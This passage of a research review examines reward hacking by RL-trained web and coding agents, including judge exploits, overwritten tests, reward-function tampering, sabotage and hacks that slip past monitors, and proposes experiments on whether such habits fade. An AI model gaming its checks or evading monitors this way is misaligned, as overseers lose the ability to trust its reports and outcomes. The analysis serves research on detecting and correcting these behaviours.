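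Zhang and colleagues trained a 31-billion-parameter model on copies of business applications and tested it on 1,140 tasks that programs scored. The results therefore don't depend on the judge that gave the reward:

| Agent | Success | Average steps on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8% | 15.4 |
| Trained with GRPO on the judge's score alone | 64.7% | 18.5 |
| Trained with the questions and credit for each step | 72.6% | 16.0 |

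The gain of 7.9 points over the judge-only agent is far too large to come from chance in the choice of tasks. However, the method also changed how credit was divided among steps, so the questions may account for only part of the gain. Neither agent shows signs of having learned to rush, since both took more steps on solved tasks than the original model. The team didn't count specific shortcuts.

Some of their later questions cover problems similar to the habits in this report. For live websites, they added 48 questions about problems such as partly applied filters, invented details and stopping with a wrong answer, and kept the 36 that agreed well enough with the judge. They used these questions only to choose among finished attempts at the same task. For GPT-5.5, choosing among up to four attempts raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 49.7% to 61.0%, with no training.

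The questions also inherit the judge's consistent errors, because they are chosen for agreeing with the judge. If the judge regularly accepted a full cart as a completed purchase, a question about whether the cart contained the right item could become a sign of success.

### Adding a check after training finds an exploit

Some trainers wait for an exploit to appear and then block it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case in a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. The verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to compare free text.

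On search tasks, the agent's final message is the only action to check. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated strings of code, which led the language model judge to accept wrong answers. Froger and colleagues added a second check on the message's style, identical for every task. They report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no figures for success or for how often the exploit occurred before and after the change.

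The verifier was otherwise very accurate. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, its precision was 99%, compared with 53% for a language-model judge alone. From the reported figures, I estimate that the judge alone passed about a third of the failures and the full verifier fewer than 1%. The exploit appeared in the only part of the verifier that depended on a model's reading of text, and a live-web judge depends on such reading for everything.

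A style check worked because the exploit looked absurd. But an agent that stops early or reports an outdated closing time writes a normal message, so a trainer would have to find the problem by reading attempts the judge passed at several points in training. The fix would then be specific to the habit, such as requiring the agent to visit the store's own page.

Froger and colleagues also tested their verifier without waiting for an agent to exploit it. They took correct sequences of actions, altered them in ways that should or should not affect the verdict, and checked that the verifier responded properly. Someone training a web agent could test the judge in the same way. They could take the record of a completed purchase, delete the click that placed the order and the page that followed, and count how often the attempt still passes. Deleting the price comparison or the visit to a product's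 page would test for other shortcuts.

### Penalising named behaviours by rule

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland et al., 2026) trained agents to fix software and carry out tasks in a terminal, and rewarded them for solving the task and for completing each stage. A language model judged some of the stages. The team worried that an agent could satisfy this judge with steps that accomplished nothing, such as running the same test over and over to look as though it were repeatedly fixing and retrying.

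They therefore wrote rules, checked by programs, against behaviours such as repeating a command back to back or running one that does nothing. If none of the attempts at a task succeeded, or at least three quarters did, a step that breaks a rule gets a reward of −1 or lower, even if its attempt succeeded. For all other tasks, every step gets the reward for its attempt's outcome. Following the rules earns no reward.

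The team ran the same 30-step training with and without these penalties. The agent trained with them solved 56.0% of tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 49.4% for the agent trained without them. The unpenalised agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than the original model, while the penalised agent almost never repeated them. The unpenalised agent also made 18.7% more tool calls, and its repeated and empty commands filled its context without helping to solve the task.

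This is the clearest evidence here that a corrected reward prevented a habit. The team counted a specific behaviour in the original model and in two trained agents whose rewards differed in only one way. But this is a single comparison, and the agents worked in a terminal instead of a browser.

The habit was also one of doing too much. A program can easily find a repeated command in a log, but to penalise a missing step it needs to know that the task required one. Rules for web agents are possible, though each would punish some good work. These examples are untested:

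| Habit | Possible rule | Good work it would punish |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | No answer to a task with several conditions before using a filter or opening an item | The results list already shows every condition |
| Answering from snippets | No answer about opening hours or prices without opening the source's page | The agent found current hours on another reliable site |
| Taking the first plausible item | No purchase of the "cheapest" item without sorting or opening a second item | The site had already sorted by price |
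| Skipping the final step | No claim of a purchase without a request to place an order | The shop's checkout ran in a way that the log didn't record |

### When strictness hurts careful work

All these corrections can make a judge reject more correct work. In the invented example, call the share of true successes that the judge passes *a* and the share of wrong endings that it passes *f*. The average rewards are then:

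- Careful: 0.35*a* + 0.20*f*
- Hasty: 0.20*a* + 0.80*f*

Lowering *a* by one point lowers the careful agent's reward by 0.35 points and the hasty one's by 0.20. Lowering *f* by one point lowers them by 0.20 and 0.80. A stricter judge therefore raises the careful agent's reward relative to the hasty one's as long as *a* falls by less than four points for each point that *f* falls. Stating the criteria first lowered GPT-4.1's *a* by three points and its *f* by 14, which is well within that limit.

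The calculation assumes that the judge passes both agents' true successes at the same rate. A strict judge may pass fewer of the careful agent's, because careful attempts are often longer and more of their evidence lies outside the last few screenshots. Suppose the judge passes 10% of wrong endings and 85% of the hasty agent's true successes. The hasty agent then averages 0.25, and the careful agent earns more only if the judge passes at least 66% of its true successes. If the judge requires proof on the screen and passes only 60% of them, the hasty agent earns more again, even though the judge still passes only 10% of wrong endings.

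Some rejections of correct work are useful because they withhold reward from a hasty agent's lucky guesses, such as buying the first search result when it happens to be the cheapest.

A strict judge can also train agents to check needlessly. Suppose all five attempts in a group are correct, but the judge passes only the three that reopened the product page before finishing. With GRPO, those three get an advantage of +0.82 and the other two get −1.22, so training reinforces reopening the page even though it made no difference to the result. When the judge only gives the agent feedback during a task, a wrong objection adds a few steps. Andrade and colleagues' criteria-first judge wrongly objected on 7.4% of tasks, and the agent still succeeded on nearly all of them (6.6% of all tasks). If the judge's verdict were used as the reward, the same objection would give a correct attempt a reward of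 0.

An agent could become reluctant to finish if a wrong answer earned less than running out of steps. Under the rules that Yang and colleagues used, both earn 0, so a stricter judge alone doesn't make it better to keep going until the step cap. But suppose the trainer changed the reward for a failed answer to −1. If the judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, answering earns more on average than running out of steps when the agent is more than 50% likely to be right. If the judge passes only 60% of right answers and still 10% of wrong ones, that threshold rises to 80%, and below it the agent does better by never answering.

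A strict judge also leaves fewer hard tasks to learn from, because dynamic sampling discards groups of attempts with no passes. If an agent truly succeeds in one attempt in five, the chance that a group of five contains at least one correct pass is 63% when the judge passes 90% of true successes, but 45% when it passes 56%. Careful work matters most on hard tasks like these.

### Getting more evidence

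A judge that can look beyond the recorded attempt may avoid this trade-off. When Cui and colleagues let a judge operate the computer, it passed fewer failures and more true successes than a judge with only the full record. On a live site, such a judge could reload the store's page and find the new closing time, but it would run into the same bot checks as the agent and would usually need the user's login to see an order history. Verifiers with access to the database can check more, but someone has to write one for each task. Hu and colleagues' survey describes trainers moving towards rewards that combine several kinds of check because the reliable ones are hard to scale. For web agents, that could mean using programs to check any condition that the browser's log or the site's records can settle, and a model judge for the rest.

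## Whether the habits last after the correction

Trainers may find a flaw in the judge only after an agent has learned from thousands of its verdicts. They can then fix the reward and continue training the same agent, or restart from the warm-start model. Restarting takes a lot of compute, since the main run by Yang and colleagues took about 300 hours of GPU time. Continuing is the better choice only if the habits fade once the reward no longer favors them.

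The web-agent experiments described so far can't show whether the habits last after the correction. Yang and colleagues compared three judges, but each run kept the same judge from start to finish. The *WebHarbor* team logged its scripts' results without using them as the reward. The remaining evidence is arithmetic about the training loop and experiments on other kinds of model, mostly ones that write code or text.

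### How an unpaid habit can survive

A corrected reward can only reinforce careful behaviour that the agent still tries. Suppose that careful attempts have fallen to 2% of the total under a lenient judge, and that half of them succeed. The trainer then switches to a verifier that hasty attempts always fail. Now one attempt in 100 earns a reward, so the chance that a group of five attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

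In the other 95% of groups, all five attempts score 0. GRPO has no differences in score to learn from, so dynamic sampling discards the group, and the hasty steps stay as likely as before. Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 wouldn't help, because all five scores would still be the same.

If the agent were still careful in 60% of its attempts, 30% of attempts would succeed, and the share of mixed groups (those with both successes and failures) would be 1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵, or about 83%. The table shows the cases in between. Its last column depends on how Yang and colleagues' system samples, which is to continue until it has 48 mixed groups.

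| Careful attempts | Attempts that succeed | Groups with mixed rewards | Attempts needed for 48 mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 83% | 290 |
| 20% | 10% | 41% | 590 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 12% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 1% | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 48,000 |

Because of this refilling, rare successes don't reduce the number of updates, but they do mean each round needs more attempts. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 attempts over 90 rounds, or 600 a round. If only 2% of attempts were careful, one round would take about eight times as many. At 0.2%, it would take nearly as many as their whole run.

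The surviving groups give a clear training signal because most contain one careful success and four hasty failures, the mix that gives a success its largest advantage. A trainer who could run the extra attempts might therefore see the habit reverse within a few rounds, but a fixed 600 attempts a round would yield only about six such groups.

The refilling can also hide the problem when a habit affects only some tasks. Suppose half the tasks are look-ups, on which the agent is careful 60% of the time, and half are purchases, on which it is careful 2% of the time. Fewer than 3 of the sampler's 48 groups would be purchases. The sampler would need about 550 attempts a round, which looks normal. The overall success rate could rise while the agent kept leaving full carts behind.

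### Shortcuts that are sometimes right

A shortcut that sometimes gives the right answer keeps earning reward under a perfect verifier. If the same agent is careful 2% of the time but its hasty attempts succeed 20% of the time, about 68% of groups are mixed, so training looks much healthier. But in most of those groups, the comparison is between a lucky hasty attempt and unlucky ones.

In the earlier case, where hasty attempts always failed, a round of 48 groups contained about 49 careful successes. Here a round contains about 3.5, along with two careful failures. Training would still favour careful attempts, because they succeed more often on average, but the signal would be many times weaker.

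A habit should therefore fade more slowly the more often the shortcut works. An agent that stops at a full cart never completes a purchase, so the verifier never rewards it. In the hardware-store example, answering from the snippet was right 60% of the time and opening the page was right 80% of the time, so the agent has only a small difference to learn from. If both were equally reliable, the reward would not favor opening the page, and the shortcut would no longer be a fault.

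### Where the policy gets pulled

Some training methods penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' probabilities are. If the warm-start model often compared prices, a penalty tied to it would keep pushing the agent back towards doing so.

Yang and colleagues set this penalty to zero to keep the training signal focused on the reward. They also left out the entropy bonus, which some methods use to keep a variety of actions likely. They sampled the agent's training output at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely choices even likelier. With two options, an agent that takes the careful one 2% of the time at a temperature of 1 takes it only about 0.8% of the time at 0.8.

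A KL penalty can also preserve a habit. *IR³* (2026) proposes several ways to repair a model that has learned to exploit its reward. The simplest is to fine-tune the model on a cleaned reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. But the original model already has the habit, so the penalty slows the loss of bad behaviour as well as good. A trainer who wanted the penalty to favour careful behaviour would have to use a model from before the habit formed as the reference.

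The warm-start model isn't necessarily careful either, because it imitated short attempts that GPT-4.1 had passed. Removing some of the bad examples may not help much. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter language model imitated 605 examples of reward hacking, mixed one to one with harmless ones. Its score on a 100-point hacking scale rose from 20.9 to 63.5. Leaving out 151 of the hacking examples, about a quarter, did not change the result. This case is more extreme than a web agent's warm start, which probably contains a much smaller share of bad examples, but it is a reason not to assume that a restarted agent is free of bad habits.

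### When the reward changes during training

The closest evidence on correcting a model partway through training comes from counselling and story writing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on scores from a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Every five steps, another language model checked 32 recent responses for patterns that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add a penalty for one of them. Every later response with that pattern lost 0.5 points.

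Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% in 200 steps. With penalties, it rose the same way until the one for that opening took effect. Other patterns that were still uncommon when penalised disappeared within a few steps. The most common patterns became much rarer but persisted at low rates, and their penalties stayed in force until the end of training.

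These leftover patterns don't prove that common habits are hard to unlearn, because the reward model still favoured them, and a pattern could survive wherever its bonus was larger than the penalty. A web agent's habits may fade more slowly than the patterns that disappeared quickly, since a verifier withholds reward from a failed shortcut but doesn't penalise the shortcut itself. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the patterns they had found, but a policy trained on the new version still learned to exploit it.

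In a coding experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models could overwrite the function that ran the tests on their code. They often tried this from the first training step, but the rewrites earned no reward, and after about ten steps the models had shifted towards solving the problems. From about step 25, they produced rewrites that worked, and hacking came back.

Ten steps without reward made the behaviour less common but did not remove it. The models started with this behaviour, though, and a habit strengthened by thousands of rewards might take longer to decline. The behaviour also came back because a working version of the trick still earned reward, which a sound verifier should prevent.

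Correcting a reward can also lead to a new exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes an agent that was rewarded for correct answers and received separate bonuses for certain behaviours. At step 1,302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. According to the guide, changing the weights only shifts the exploit to another part of the reward, and the fix is to reward the behaviours only when the answer is correct. A bonus for opening pages could cause the same problem.

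In an earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward. A small share of the time, the models went on to rewrite their own reward function. Retraining them not to game the early tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, including attempted sabotage. Safety training with chat-style prompts corrected their behaviour in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted on tasks where the models acted on their own over many steps.

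These faults are more serious than buying the wrong lamp, so the rates don't carry over to web agents. But the second study raises the concern that a correction may work only in the kind of situation where the trainer applied it. A verifier on rebuilt websites might remove a habit there but not on live ones.

### Monitors that penalise hacking

Another way to correct a reward is to add a monitor, a second check that looks for hacking and changes the reward when it finds any. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter language model, with ten training runs for each design. In their main setting, the model wrote code and could earn full reward by overwriting the tests. Some monitors were language models that read the code, and others were probes, small classifiers that read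 the model's internal activations.

The monitors ran from the first step, so the experiments test whether a monitor can prevent a habit, not whether it can remove an established one. In most runs with a simple penalty, the model still learned to hack. The hacks also became harder for the judge to recognise. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% in judge-monitored runs, although the judge was instructed not to take such explanations at face value. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, so switching judges would not have solved the problem.

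Random errors were much less damaging. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and erred at random, and these did as well as the real monitors or better. They explain the 90% case by comparing average rewards. A hack earned 3.5 points and lost 3 of them 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 points for code that ran and 3 more in the 35% of cases where it was correct, and lost 3 points 10% of the time by mistake, for an average of 1.25. The model had no pattern in the errors to exploit, so honest attempts earned more on average.

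In one design, a perfect monitor dropped all hacked attempts from the updates without penalising them, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Wong and colleagues counted an attempt as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. When the model overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, the attempt kept its reward, and training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution.

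A web verifier that checks only the outcome would have the same weakness, because it would keep rewarding an agent that bought the first lamp on the page and happened to be right. Requiring the agent to visit the pages the task depends on would partly fix this.

Easier tasks also helped. When the untrained model could solve a fifth of the problems, all unmonitored runs learned to hack. When it could solve about half, 60% did, and hacking began about 70 steps later. This fits the arithmetic above, since training reinforces honest work more when it succeeds more often. A trainer trying to undo a habit could start with short purchases that the agent can finish.

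In two other settings, medical advice and short biographies, Wong and colleagues combined a more sensitive threshold, easier tasks and a stronger judge. Hacking fell to about the same rate as in a model trained without the loophole. But they report that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising only the hacks that a detector could recognise also led models to adopt hacks it missed. Similarly, a rule against answering without visiting a page could lead web agents to make the one-step visits described earlier.

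### Why the habits might fade quickly

Web agents' habits should be easier to undo than those of the models in these studies. A verifier that reads the shop's database leaves much less to exploit than a judge that reads an explanation, because nothing the agent writes in its final message can add an order to the database. Once the reward depends on the order, it strongly favors checking out more often in a model that still sometimes does so.

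Careful attempts may also never become as rare as 2%. Yang and colleagues' finished agent passed over 90% of tasks at least once in four tries, but only about two-thirds on a single try, so its attempts at the same task still differed a good deal. They also made 600 attempts a round, in groups of five, and kept 48 groups, which implies that roughly 40% of groups had mixed verdicts. Both results rest on model judges, and neither shows how the attempts differed, so they are only weak evidence that careful behaviour survived.

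A very lenient judge may stop strengthening a habit before careful attempts disappear. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a run with a language model as judge ended with a training reward of 1.000, meaning the judge passed essentially every attempt. The agent learns nothing from a group in which all five attempts pass, so the balance between careful and hasty attempts would stay about the same.

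A behaviour that dominates in training can also disappear when the prompt changes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solving number puzzles could cheat by changing the file that checked their answers. When the training prompt included a line about this loophole, they used it nearly 100% of the time. The cheating almost entirely stopped, without any retraining, when the researchers removed that line at test time.

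That result is encouraging, because even a near-universal behaviour had not become fixed. But the instruction gave the models a clear signal of when to cheat. A web agent that learns to stop at the cart gets no such signal, because the shop looks the same before and after the trainer corrects the reward.

Restarting training on a repaired reward also has some support, though only from simulated control problems. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies from scratch on reward functions that its method had already repaired. The new policies came close to the best possible performance in all three simulations, which involved traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A restarted agent can therefore still find new flaws if it trains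 for longer than the runs used to test the reward.

A habit that always fails the verifier should fade quickly as long as the agent still tries the alternative fairly often. Habits are most likely to last if they are often right or if they affect a type of task the agent has almost stopped completing.

### An experiment that would decide it

The most direct test is to train an agent under a lenient judge, switch to a verifier, and count the habits before and after the switch. Parts of this design already exist. Sun and colleagues trained two agents on graphical interfaces, changing only the judge, and compared every verdict with the result of an executable check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained copies of one model for 150 steps each, against an exact check and against weakened ones. The model's true score rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 under the exact check. Under one weakened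 check it fell to 0.667, though that check scored it at 0.940. The missing step is to continue training the model from that weakened check under the exact one.

For web agents, the copied sites in *WebHarbor* are a natural place to do this, because they can return to a known state and already have scripts for 2,288 training tasks. The experiment needs three runs from the same warm-start model:

| Run | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 |
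|---|---|---|
| Lenient throughout | Lenient judge | Lenient judge |
| Switched | Lenient judge | Verifier |
| Verifier throughout | Verifier | Verifier |

The run that uses the verifier throughout also serves as the restart, since restarting means training the warm-start model on the verifier. Comparing it with the switched run at round 100 shows how much lasting harm the lenient phase did. Comparing the verifier run at round 50 with the switched run at round 100 shows whether it was better to keep the old agent or start again, because each has then had 50 rounds of the verifier. The researchers should also report the number of attempts in each round, since a recovery that takes five rounds could still use more attempts than a restart.

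The lenient phase must first produce the habits. A GPT-4.1 judge might not do so reliably, so a better choice would be the untuned 8-billion-parameter judge that led to reward hacking in Yang and colleagues' comparison. The researchers could also plant a bias in the judge, as Wang and colleagues did. For example, a bonus for finishing with an item in the cart would produce a known habit, and setting the bonus's weight to zero would then remove the cause without changing anything else.

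The sites would need changes too. Because *WebHarbor* keeps answers off the results pages, an agent trained there can't learn to trust snippets. The researchers would have to put answers back into the snippets for some tasks and make a known share of those answers out of date. For the cheapest-item tasks, they would need shops where the first result is sometimes right.

At every tenth round, the researchers would pause training and run the agent on a fixed set of tasks to count each habit. The arithmetic above gives rough predictions of how fast each one should fade:

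| Habit | What to count | Expected speed of fading |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Wrong answers that ten more steps would have corrected | Slower the more often early answers are right |
| Answering from snippets | Answers about changing facts with no visit to the source page | Slow if most snippets are current and the verifier checks only the answer |
| Taking the first plausible item | Choices that change when the listings change order | Slower on sites where the first result is often right |
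| Skipping the final step | Items in the cart with no request to place an order | Fast if the agent still sometimes checks out |

The counts should use the same sampling temperature as training. Yang and colleagues ran some of their evaluations at a temperature of zero, where the agent always takes its most likely action. At that setting, an agent that normally checks prices 40% of the time could appear never to check them, and one that has recovered to 60% could appear always to check them.

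The training reward alone would be misleading, especially when the trainer switches from a lenient judge to a verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, *p*, from the share of accepted attempts that are hacks, *q*, so the share accepted and correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose a lenient judge accepts 50% of attempts early in training, one-fifth of them wrongly, and later accepts 70%, half of them wrongly. The reward rises by 20 points while correct work falls from 40% to 35%. At the switch, the reward drops to 35% at once, although the agent hasn't changed. Only a later rise in correct work, along with the habit counts, can show a recovery.

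Some of the fixed tasks should come from the 30 *WebHarbor* sites that the team kept out of training. If a habit disappeared on the training sites but not on these, the agent would have learned to succeed on particular sites without becoming more careful in general. A small set of live sites would be a stricter test, though people would have to check the results.

To test whether a faded habit was gone, the researchers could bring back the lenient judge for ten rounds at the end. If the habit returned much faster than it had first appeared, the agent had not fully lost it. This matters because a trainer who corrects one judge may later use another with the same weakness.

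One run of each kind wouldn't be enough, because a single recovery or relapse could be luck. In Wong and colleagues' study, the same design sometimes led to hacking in four runs out of ten. Repeating the three runs five times, at 100 rounds each, would take about 5,000 GPU hours at the rate Yang and colleagues report, or somewhat less if each switched run continued from the first 50 rounds of a lenient one.
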